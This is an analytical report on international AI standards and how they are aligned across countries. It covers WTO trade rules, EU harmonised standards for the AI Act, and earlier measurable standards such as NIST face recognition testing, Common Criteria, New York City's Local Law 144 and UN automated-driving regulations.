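ISO and IEC distinguish three degrees of correspondence between a national standard and an international one. An identical standard has the same technical content as the international one, with only small editorial changes. A modified standard contains technical changes that the national body must mark and explain. If the body doesn't mark them clearly, or changes too much, the two standards are "not equivalent".

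India's proposed adoption of TS 12791 shows how little a national body has to write. The September 2025 draft leaves out the technical content because it is identical to the ISO/IEC text. Readers are to replace "International Standard" with "Indian Standard" and the decimal comma with a point. The draft also lists identical Indian versions of three standards that TS 12791 refers to, on data quality, AI terms and test documentation. Without these versions, the same sentence could require different things in India and elsewhere.

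When Europe adopts an International Standard such as ISO/IEC 12792, its national bodies must withdraw conflicting standards of their own. They don't have to do this for TS 12791, because Europe adopted it as a Technical Specification.

Organisations can follow the same standard and still apply different tests. TS 12791 requires each organisation to set its own tolerances, so a lender in Mumbai could tolerate errors in 10% of cases and one in Munich in only 2%, and both could conform.

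Where countries use different frameworks, officials can publish a mapping table, or "crosswalk", that matches the items in one framework to those in another. NIST and Singapore's regulator IMDA published one in October 2023 for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify. For example, organisations following NIST's framework evaluate fairness and document the results, and a company that has run AI Verify's fairness tests can offer the test results as evidence. Other tables match NIST's framework to ISO/IEC 42001.

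A table that matches the items in one framework to those in another saves a company from starting again, but it matches topics, not how strict the requirements are. NIST sets no fairness metric or limit, so a match doesn't show that a company passing one assessment would pass another. More is lost when tables are chained together. If a second framework covers 80 of the 100 items in a first, and a third covers 80 of the 100 items in the second, the third may cover only 60 of the original items. A fourth framework that covers 80% of the third could cover only 40.

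### The trade rule and its exceptions

Governments have a legal reason to prefer international standards. Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, part of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, requires members to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, which are mandatory rules for products, where such standards exist or are nearly complete. A similar duty applies to procedures for assessing conformity. If another country challenges a regulation that follows such a standard for a legitimate purpose, such as protecting health, the regulation is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless the challenger shows otherwise.

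The exception covers standards that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective, for instance because of a country's climate or fundamental technological problems. Developing countries are also not expected to use standards that don't suit their development needs.

The agreement doesn't list the bodies whose standards count. In 2000 the WTO committee in charge of it agreed on six principles for developing international standards:

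- transparency, which means publishing plans and drafts and allowing time for comments
- openness to the relevant bodies of all WTO members
- impartiality and consensus, so that no supplier, country or region gets favoured treatment
- effectiveness and relevance to what regulators and markets need
- coherence, which means not duplicating or contradicting other bodies' work
- a development dimension, which means helping poorer countries to take part

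Weiss (2016), writing on the website of ASTM, a US standards body, argued that under these principles, whether a standard is international depends on the process used to write it, not on the organisation's name. On this view, IEEE could write an international standard as well as ISO can. But the process has to be open in practice. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat rules on dolphin-safe tuna fishing as an international standard, because countries could join the group behind them only by invitation. An industry association that wanted its AI benchmark to count as an international standard would probably face the same question about who can join.

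In 2002 the Appellate Body sided with Peru in a dispute over sardines, reasoning that a regulation can't use a standard "as a basis" if it contradicts that standard. EU rules reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, while an international food standard allowed Peru to sell a related fish as, for example, "Pacific sardines".

For AI, this reasoning gives the trade rule surprisingly little force, because the rule can align regulations only as far as the standard is specific. TR 24027 leaves the fairness metric and limit open, so one country could choose one of its metrics and a limit of 5 percentage points, a neighbour could choose another metric and a limit of 20, and neither would contradict it.

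The agreement is also limited to goods, and a chatbot that people use over the internet is probably a service. Enforcement has been weaker since December 2019, when the Appellate Body lost the ability to hear new appeals. Still, the EU notified its proposed AI Act to the WTO in 2021, and the committee later discussed it as a trade concern. Notifying a draft gives other countries a chance to object before the wording is final.

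### Why existing ISO/IEC standards did not suffice for the AI Act

The EU's main reason for writing its own AI standards fits the trade rule's exception because it is, in effect, that the international ones are inappropriate for the AI Act's purpose. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* makes this argument in a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. It says that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

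ISO's general guidance on risk management defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses 1,000 loans a year. Each mistake costs the bank €50 in lost profit and the applicant €1,000 in more expensive borrowing elsewhere. Fixing the software would cost €200,000 a year. Since the bank loses only €50,000 a year by leaving it alone, a manager who looks only at profit would accept the risk. But the applicants lose €1 million a year, so someone assessing harm to people would fix it. The bank's objectives could include treating applicants fairly, but ISO's definition of risk doesn't require that.

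The JRC also wants standards to cover the AI product throughout its life, as well as the organisation behind it. The standards should contain requirements clear enough to verify, because a document with only guidance can't give a company the presumption of conformity. They should apply across sectors as far as possible, cover modern techniques such as generative AI, and fit together as a set. The JRC warns against too many requirements, especially abstract ones.

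According to the paper, a standard may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, but it should specify the criteria a provider uses to choose them and the evidence needed to show that the choice was suitable. This is stricter than letting a provider choose any threshold, but two providers could still justify different ones.

ISO's *Harnessing international standards for responsible AI development and governance*, a 2025 policy brief, supports alignment with ISO standards, arguing that fragmented rules make compliance more expensive, complicate sales across borders and encourage companies to move undesirable work to places with weak oversight. The brief says international standards can be adapted to national circumstances. It also says they are not purely technical, citing ISO/IEC 42001, which considers how relations within an organisation affect whether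 it notices and handles risks.

That example doesn't answer the criticism very well, because it is still about the organisation. A better example is ISO/IEC 42001's requirement that companies assess how their systems could affect individuals and society. Since the JRC wrote its brief, ISO and IEC have also published ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment. But it only gives guidance, so it would fail the JRC's test that a standard must contain requirements.

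The JRC recommends building on ISO/IEC work where it fits, including the transparency taxonomy, parts of ISO/IEC 42001 and general standards on cybersecurity and conformity assessment. A European standard that uses an international vocabulary and adds its own requirements would keep some of the benefit of alignment, because a foreign developer could reuse its documentation and would need new work only for the added requirements.

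### Fifty interviews about fairness standards

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi, examines whether international standards can help make language models fair. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, deliberately choosing people in different positions, including members of bodies like ISO, people from rival industry groups, and users of standards in government and companies. They included users because people who write standards have an interest in seeing more of them. One interviewee said that some standards-makers see every problem as one that needs a standard.

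Interviews are good for finding the range of problems, but these can't show how common each view is because the sample wasn't random. The interviewees generally agreed that international standards could play some role, and thought the established standards bodies had strong reputations and sound procedures. They also described four difficulties.

Few companies adopt international AI standards other than ISO/IEC 42001. Industry groups and government institutes publish competing documents, so companies are unsure which to follow. Certification might help, but a model can change soon after an auditor certifies it.

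Fairness also involves value judgments, which technical committees have little experience making. One interviewee said that deploying a standard that followed the American four-fifths rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom. This seems too strong if the standard only requires measurement, since calculating a ratio breaks no law. Legal trouble would more likely start if software changed individual decisions by race or sex to reach the rule's 80% threshold.

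Participation has grown but is uneven. SC 42 had 45 participating members by the time of the study, up from 31 in 2020, but interviewees said that delegations from poorer countries were smaller and often abstained. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) makes the same points about adoption and participation, but it cites this study for them, so it isn't independent evidence.

Standards work is still difficult because it moves much more slowly than language models change, and researchers don't yet agree on how to measure fairness in open-ended text.

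Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the established bodies should stick to "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand well, and write fairly general standards for processes and management. Industry groups such as MLCommons and government AI institutes would write the detailed test specifications and update them more often. They considered letting the newer groups take over completely, as happened with internet standards. They rejected this because internet companies needed common standards for their products to connect at all, while AI companies have much less reason to agree on standards that mainly protect other people.

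The division of labour would make tests more current, but it has a drawback that the researchers don't discuss. Countries would vote on the general standard, but the metric and the test data, which largely decide who passes, would come from groups in which most countries have no vote. The trade rule might not cover those specifications. An SC 42 committee could reduce the problem by voting on a dated version of a specification and reviewing it every year.

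### Where governments stood in 2025 and 2026

The United States favours voluntary, industry-led standards and has long wanted bodies other than ISO, IEC and ITU to count as international too. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, set out to spread American AI systems and standards abroad. It said that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. Anyone who keeps a mapping table to that framework would need to check the table after such a revision.

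The US still helps develop AI standards. ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, and NIST has begun writing "zero drafts", early texts that it develops with a wide group of people and then offers to standards bodies. But countries look unlikely to agree on a limit for unequal selection rates while US agencies are abandoning disparate impact.

China works within ISO and IEC while also building its own AI standards. In 2024 its industry ministry proposed creating more than 50 national and industry AI standards by 2026 and helping to write more than 20 international ones. In July 2025 the government also proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai.

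The EU adopts international standards when they fit its law and writes its own when they don't. Companies that want to sell in Europe may follow the European standards elsewhere too, to avoid making two products. Roberts and Ziosi think it is unclear whether companies will do this with AI.

Lower-income countries can save a lot of work by adopting a finished standard, as India is doing. They can also write their own. In April 2024 Kenya notified the WTO of a code of practice for AI applications, the first AI-specific measure notified by a developing country. The risk of adopting a standard is that people elsewhere chose its examples and test data. A speech recogniser that passes tests on American and European voices may work badly in Nairobi, and a Kenyan regulator without local test data would have trouble showing this.

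ISO, IEC and ITU tried to bring these countries together at a summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) predicted more than 300 participants from 65 countries. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reported that about 270 people from 49 countries attended. Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* (2025) says the attendees were personally invited.

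In the resulting Seoul Statement, the three organisations pledged to consider how AI interacts with people and society, better understand how standards affect human rights, include more kinds of participants, and work with companies on training. South Korea's prime minister called it a blueprint for the AI era, according to the British industry body techUK (2025), but it is a thin one, with no metric, deadline or list of standards to write. It binds no government, because its signatories were the standards bodies. It may still help people who share the JRC's main complaint and want committees to treat harm to individuals as part of their job.

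### One standard, or common tests with national limits

The argument for a single global standard goes roughly like this.

1. Developers sell AI systems in many countries.
2. Different national requirements make developers repeat tests, which costs money without improving the systems.
3. A single standard with the same metrics and limits everywhere would end the repetition.
4. Governments could agree on those metrics and limits.
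5. Countries would lose nothing important by sharing the same limits.

If all five are true, governments should adopt one standard.

Premise 1 is true, and Premise 2 is partly true. Economists at the WTO also want countries to prevent fragmented digital rules, according to a summary of their *World Trade Report 2025* by WITA, a trade association in Washington. But some repeated testing is useful, because a label reader that works on German packaging may fail on Hindi packaging, and tests on German packaging alone would not reveal this.

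Most of the saving from an international standard comes from sharing the test method, and countries can still set their own limits. Suppose a laboratory tests a label reader on 2,995 photographs and finds six failures. It can report with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.4%. A country with a limit of 1% can accept the product and a country with a limit of 0.1% can reject it, without either running a new test. They only have to agree on what counts as a failure, how to choose the photographs, and how to calculate the uncertainty.

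Premises 4 and 5 are the weakest. The United States, the European Union and China are unlikely to agree on fairness limits because their positions and discrimination laws differ. Countries also differ in what they can gain from a system. A clinic with no pharmacist might reasonably accept a label reader with a 0.5% failure rate if its staff make more mistakes without it, while a well-staffed hospital might refuse the same product.

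Countries can avoid both problems by using the same test methods and setting their own limits, provided that different laboratories get the same results and publish them in full. A country with a different limit cannot use a result reported only as a "pass". Each country could add test data for its own languages and legally protected groups.

A government could abuse its freedom to set limits by choosing one that only domestic companies meet. Common methods make this easier to spot, because foreign companies can show how close their products came and ask for the reasons behind the limit. WTO rules on unnecessary trade barriers would then provide a way to complain, at least for goods.

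National limits also work poorly for harms that cross borders. When hiring software treats applicants unfairly, the harm falls mostly in the country that permitted the software. But when a model helps someone attack computer networks, the victims can be anywhere, so a country with a strict limit is still at risk from models permitted under laxer limits elsewhere. The case for a common minimum is much stronger for harms of this second kind.

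Software in one country has to read hidden marks in AI-generated images from another. Governments could disagree about how many marks must survive cropping, but they would still need either a shared format or a separate detector for every format in use.

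## Earlier measurable standards that spread or stalled

Countries can measure face recognition errors in the same way while setting their own limits. The EU's border system and US government login services count the same two kinds of error but allow different amounts of each. Measurable rules for IT security, hiring software and self-driving cars have had more mixed results.

### Biometric testing

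Biometric systems recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or other characteristics. A face recognition program scores the similarity of two images and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. Its false match rate is the share of comparisons between images of different people that it wrongly reports as matches. Its false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

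Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so a developer could make either rate look excellent by ignoring the other. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 1* (2021), the second edition of a 2006 standard, therefore requires testers to report both rates at the same threshold. Testers must also estimate the uncertainty, and may not recruit people whose faces or fingerprints were used to develop the system. These requirements apply to the test, so a product such as a camera can't conform to the standard.

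Showing with 95% confidence that a false match rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent comparisons without a false match. Pairing 246 people with one another gives 30,135 comparisons, but these aren't independent because each person appears in 245 of them. ISO/IEC warns that simple rules for sample size overstate confidence in biometric results, and that the number of people matters more than the number of attempts.

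NIST runs the best-known face recognition tests, using large collections of government photographs to test software that developers submit. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, examined 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were police mugshots, photographs from visa and immigration applications, and pictures taken at US border crossings.

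False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. With good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China reversed the pattern for East Asian faces. A few database-search programs had no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so large gaps weren't inevitable.

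Grother and colleagues also found a flaw in how most academic studies measured these gaps. The studies adjusted the threshold to give every group the same false match rate, then compared false non-matches. A real border gate uses one threshold for everyone, so the adjustment hides the difference in false match rates, which is the larger of the two.

Standards for measuring demographic gaps in biometric performance came later. According to Biometric Update's *Standard for measuring face biometrics bias coming*, NIST was still doing most of this testing in 2022. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 10* followed in October 2024, after a unanimous vote reported by Biometric Update. It sets requirements for estimating and reporting the gaps, and gives several ways to summarise them.

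The size of a reported disparity depends heavily on how the error rates are summarised. If an algorithm's false match rates for three groups are 1, 10 and 100 in a million, the highest is 100 times the lowest, but only 2.7 times the average. It is ten times the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three rates. NIST favoured comparison with the geometric mean, and part 10 includes it. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes results in which this ratio ranged from just over 6 to more than 300 for false matches.

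Comparing groups by the ratio of their error rates can mislead. An algorithm with rates of 1 and 100 in a million looks much less fair than one with rates of 1,000 and 2,000, although the second is worse for both groups. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) avoids this problem by setting a limit that applies to every group. When US government services use biometrics for logging in, the false match rate must be one in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups, in tests that follow ISO/IEC 19795-1. The previous limit was one in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. The guidelines also recommend a false non-match rate below 5%.

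The EU set different accuracy requirements for its Entry/Exit System, which records visitors from outside the bloc. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) requires a false non-match rate below 1% for faces when the false match rate is 0.05%. An EU agency must measure accuracy at least once a month on images from the border.

The American standard allows one-fifth the false match rate that the EU standard does, but a higher false non-match rate. The difference is reasonable because someone who can't log in can try again, while each failure at a border lengthens the queue. One test that covers many thresholds can serve both authorities, although the EU still needs measurements from its own borders.

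Several things probably helped the metric and the public test to develop together. Whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, whereas testing hiring software requires agreement on who counts as "qualified". NIST had millions of photographs that no company could easily collect. Governments were large buyers of face recognition and needed to compare suppliers. In 2018, NIST tested 127 algorithms from 39 developers, which it called "the bulk of the industry".

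NIST has also kept the test current by running it continuously and accepting a new submission from each developer every four months. In March 2026, the American company Iris ID and Vietnam's FPT Telecom entered the comparison test for the first time, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. NIST found that face recognition software became 20 times better at searching a database between 2014 and 2018. The public test may have contributed, but it is hard to say how much because developers were also switching to neural networks in those years.

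Even this test leaves out an important use. Police sometimes ask a face recognition program for, say, the 50 most similar faces in a database, whatever their scores. If the person isn't in the database, all 50 are wrong, and the result depends on how well an officer judges them. NIST's 2019 study didn't cover the officer's judgement.

### Common Criteria for IT security

Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is a standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards. The developer writes down what the product is supposed to protect and against whom. An approved laboratory checks those claims, and a national body issues the certificate.

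The best-known measure in the Common Criteria is a scale of seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1 the laboratory mainly tests the product's functions. At EAL4 it also examines the design and some of the source code, and EAL7 requires a formal, mathematical treatment of the design. The level measures how thoroughly the laboratory checked the product's security claims. A product with modest claims can get a high level and still be easy to attack in ways the claims don't cover.

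Microsoft got a Common Criteria EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in 2002, against requirements that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. The following year, the Blaster worm spread through computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate wasn't false, but the conditions it covered excluded the attackers many buyers worried about.

Governments created much of the demand. From July 2002, US policy required agencies to choose evaluated products when buying off-the-shelf security technology for national security systems. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement also let developers use one certificate in many countries. Its 2000 version covered assurance levels up to EAL4.

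Developers complained that an evaluation could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take so long that a newer version of the product was on sale before the certificate arrived. Much of the work was writing documents for the evaluators. The US Government Accountability Office examined the American scheme in *Information Assurance* (2006) and found that it lacked performance measures, which made it hard to show how much the evaluations improved security.

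In September 2014, a new arrangement narrowed what members have to recognise. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's information security agency (BSI), members recognise certificates based on "collaborative protection profiles", which are common sets of requirements for one type of product. Otherwise, they recognise evaluations only up to EAL2, along with checks on how the developer fixes flaws.

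Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)* lists profiles for products such as firewalls and biometric systems for unlocking devices. Supporting documents describe how to evaluate products against the profiles. The members seem to have decided that they could trust a foreign laboratory more to follow a detailed method than to use its judgement in a deep but loosely specified examination.

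The system remains in use. Cyprus joined in August 2025 as a country that accepts certificates but doesn't issue them, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. There is still demand for deeper evaluations. In *Common Criteria certificates*, atsec, a testing laboratory, lists its own 2026 certificates at EAL3 and EAL4, with additions, under the EU's scheme. But developers can no longer count on full recognition of such certificates outside Europe.

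### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* requires employers to have certain hiring and promotion software audited for bias every year. They must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the software. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The required metric is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations are a strength of the city's method because they reveal gaps like the one in the earlier example, where the system looked fair by sex and by race separately but the ratio for Black women was 0.6.

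Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these tools, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median for the whole sample, which can miss unfairness among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups and 50 in each score above the median, so the ratio of the two groups' rates is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them come from one group, the ratio of the interview rates is 0.25.

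Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, as long as it meets the other requirements and doesn't break discrimination law. Auditors often flag ratios below 0.8, the old four-fifths threshold, but the law doesn't require the employer to act on them.

A good ratio doesn't show that the tool works, either. A tool that picked applicants at random would tend to have ratios close to 1, given enough applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. Testing whether a tool is fair and useful would also require a measure of accuracy.

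Each employer arranges an audit with an independent auditor, and no laboratory runs different tools on the same applicants, so the results are hard to compare. A ratio of 0.7 at one company and 0.9 at another could reflect different software or just different applicants.

Very few employers published audit results or notices under New York City's AI audit law. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found public results from five companies in the first months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (under 5%) and 13 notices to applicants (just over 3%).

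The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether theirs do. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be ignoring its duties. Outsiders can't tell which, so the 95% of employers without a published audit didn't necessarily break the law. The share of covered employers that had published an audit would be 100% if the law covered only the 18 with reports, and under 5% if it covered all 391.

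Employers also have an incentive not to publish their audits. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, while a poor impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. Employers with good results have more reason to publish, so the public audits probably make hiring software in general look better than it is.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). AI Audits USA, a vendor, reports in *Local Law 144 statistics* that the city agency flagged one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. The agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted in 100 Percent Bronx's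 *New Yorkers Deserve a Transparent Hiring Process* (2025).

Complaints were a poor substitute for inspections, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have little reason to complain. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement could considerably raise the number of published audits, but it wouldn't make them comparable.

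### Automated driving under the UN vehicle agreements

A 1958 UN agreement lets countries adopt common technical rules for vehicles and recognise each other's approvals. When Germany approves a car's brakes under one of these rules, Japan has to accept the approval if it applies the same rule. The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea take part. The United States and China don't, although both belong to a separate 1998 agreement that produces common rules without mutual recognition.

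In 2020, the UN's vehicle forum adopted Regulation 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The original version covered speeds up to 60 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. This narrow scope allowed the drafters to write numerical tests. For example, at 60 km/h the system must leave a gap of at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres, to the car in front.

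The most interesting number concerns a slower car that cuts in. The system must avoid a collision if the time until impact, when the other car enters the lane, is at least

*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds before braking starts and then assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared. Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other car 30, so *v* is 8.33. The automated car closes 2.9 metres before it brakes and another 5.8 metres while it brakes. If the other car cuts in at least 8.7 metres ahead, the system has to avoid it, provided the sideways movement was visible for long enough beforehand. If the gap is smaller, a collision doesn't automatically mean failure.

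This threshold comes from physics and an assumption about reasonable braking, so it doesn't depend on what the manufacturer considers acceptable. National approval authorities, or test organisations they appoint, check the system on a track and on the road. They also review the manufacturer's safety documents, because a few set manoeuvres can't cover everything that happens on a motorway.

Manufacturers wanted the regulation because they needed approval to sell such cars, and one approval gave them access to many markets. Mercedes-Benz got the first approval under it in December 2021, and in 2022 the forum raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. But only a few car models followed. Countries recognize each other's vehicle approvals, but each country's traffic law still determines whether the driver may look away from the road.

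On 24 June 2026, the forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations of their kind. One text, number 185, is under the 1958 agreement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The other is under the 1998 agreement, which gives the United States and China a common text to work from but doesn't oblige them to accept foreign approvals.

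The new rules rely much less on fixed numbers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the text for the 1998 agreement requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough. They must also test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after it goes on sale.

The change makes sense, because nobody can list every situation that a driverless car will meet in a city, let alone write a formula for each. But it makes mutual recognition harder, because two authorities can easily agree on whether a car stopped within 8.7 metres but may disagree on whether a long safety case is convincing. A country that applies Regulation 185 will have to rely on the foreign authority's judgement. Common Criteria was in a similar position before 2014.

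Some countries may want more detail than the common text provides. According to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, one delegate at a January 2026 meeting described a national regulation that adds more detailed provisions to the UN draft. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning that would need more refinement as the technology matures.

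Keeping vehicle regulations up to date takes a lot of work. Many older rules assume that somebody is driving, and by June 2026 expert groups had submitted 92 proposed amendments to 88 existing regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A paper from the Council of the European Union shows that changes to Regulation 157 were on the agenda of the same June session. The forum's regular meetings at least give it a routine way to make such changes.

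### Which factors go with success

The table separates the two generations of driving rules because they measure such different things.

| | Face recognition | Common Criteria | Local Law 144 | Lane keeping (Regulation 157) | Driverless systems (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed metric | Yes, two error rates | Partly, levels of scrutiny | Yes, the impact ratio | Yes, distances and times | Few fixed numbers |
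| Shared test | Yes, run by NIST | Mainly for products with a common profile | No, each audit uses its own data | Yes, common track and road tests | Common methods, but each safety case differs |
| Legal or market demand | Strong, from government buyers | Strong, from government buyers | A legal duty with weak enforcement | Approval needed for sale | Approval needed for sale in countries that apply the rules |
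| Recognition abroad | Informal | Formal, narrowed in 2014 | None | Formal under the 1958 agreement | Formal under the 1958 agreement only |
| Upkeep | Continuous testing | Profiles revised, but certificates cover specific versions | Annual audits, few of them public | Regular amendments | Planned monitoring and amendments |
| Outcome | Spread widely | Spread, then narrowed | Stalled | Rules spread, few products | Too early to judge |

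Whether a standard spreads seems to depend most on having a shared test and a buyer or regulator who needs the result. Local Law 144 has a precise metric and a legal duty, but these are not enough without comparable tests and someone who checks compliance. Common Criteria had strong demand and formal recognition from the start, but its members later limited recognition mostly to evaluations that used a common profile or were fairly shallow. Formal recognition seems less important, because face recognition metrics spread without a treaty.

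The quick uptake of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a standard can spread without measuring performance. But a metric matters if the standard is meant to help buyers in different countries learn how well a product works.

Four cases can't prove much of this. Even if each of the five factors were simply present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the table contains only a handful. The factors also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which one made a standard spread or stall. For example, strong demand may lead governments to pay for a shared test, and a successful standard attracts money for its upkeep.

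A rival explanation is that face recognition and lane keeping may be easier to measure, however the standards were organised. Testers can check whether a system identified the right person or whether a car hit something. If that is the main reason, copying NIST's arrangements would do little for the fairness of a chatbot. It would help more with a label reader, because pharmacists can check its answers.

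These cases are also well known, so they leave out standards that failed before anyone noticed them. The UN vehicle agreement would be a better place to look for evidence, because its more than 180 numbered regulations share one system of recognition. Researchers could compare how widely countries apply the regulations that use numerical tests with how widely they apply those that rely mainly on documents. This wouldn't settle the matter for AI, but it would hold far more factors constant than comparing face recognition with a city's hiring law.

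## The European standards for the AI Act, 2023 to 2026

The EU's AI Act has created strong demand for standards, as government purchasing did for face recognition tests. But most of the standards the Act relies on aren't finished. In October 2026 the EU gave legal effect to the first of them, which covers how companies manage quality. The standards on robustness, bias and transparency were still drafts in the most recent lists.

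### How a standard gets legal effect

The AI Act sets its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of robustness. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. These are European standards that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI writes at the European Commission's request to support a law.

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that lists the legal requirements the standards should cover.
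2. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the drafts. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers and advisers but don't write the text.
3. National standards bodies comment on each draft and vote on it.
4. The Commission checks whether the published standard matches the Act.
5. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clause covers which legal requirement.

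Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If an inspector doubts that a hiring tool is robust enough and no cited standard exists, the company has to explain why its own tests show an "appropriate" level of robustness. If the company has followed a cited standard on robustness, the inspector has to show that the tool breaks the law anyway. The inspector can rebut the presumption, which covers only the requirements listed in the annex.

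Companies may prove compliance without harmonised standards, but this can be expensive. A company that sells face recognition for a high-risk use may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or their official substitute. Otherwise it must pay an outside body to do the assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, contains a similar rule for products such as medical devices. Where product law lets a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following standards, the manufacturer must also have applied standards that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so it loses this option if even one standard is missing.

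In place of a harmonised standard, the Commission may adopt a common specification, which gives the same presumption of conformity. It may do so only if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver something that doesn't meet the request or protect fundamental rights well enough. There must also be no suitable standard to cite and none expected within a reasonable time. A company that doesn't follow a common specification must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, so common specifications put more pressure on companies than harmonised standards do.

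The standards bodies missed their deadline in 2025, but in July 2026 the amending regulation still listed common specifications as late. The Commission would probably have faced the same technical problems as the committee, with fewer experts to solve them. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, warns that using common specifications more widely before the EU reforms its standards system could cause fragmentation and uncertainty.

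### The missed deadline and the emergency measures

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, in a decision numbered C(2023)3215, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. It asked for standards in ten areas:

- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- logging
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

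The AI Act was still a proposal at that point. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2024, so the committee spent the first year of a two-year project working to support a law whose text could still change. It had not finished a standard by the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with a new one, C(2025)3871, which matched the final Act.

By autumn the delay was serious, because the duties for hiring software and other listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to ETUC, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects on 30 September unless they were directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause would last until the requested standards had completed their enquiry and the working groups had dealt with the comments.

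CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes further, "exceptional" measures that the boards adopted two weeks later, intended to make the standards available by the end of 2026. The boards asked JTC 21 to have a small group of its active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided that a draft that passed its enquiry could be published without a second, formal vote. The committee would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

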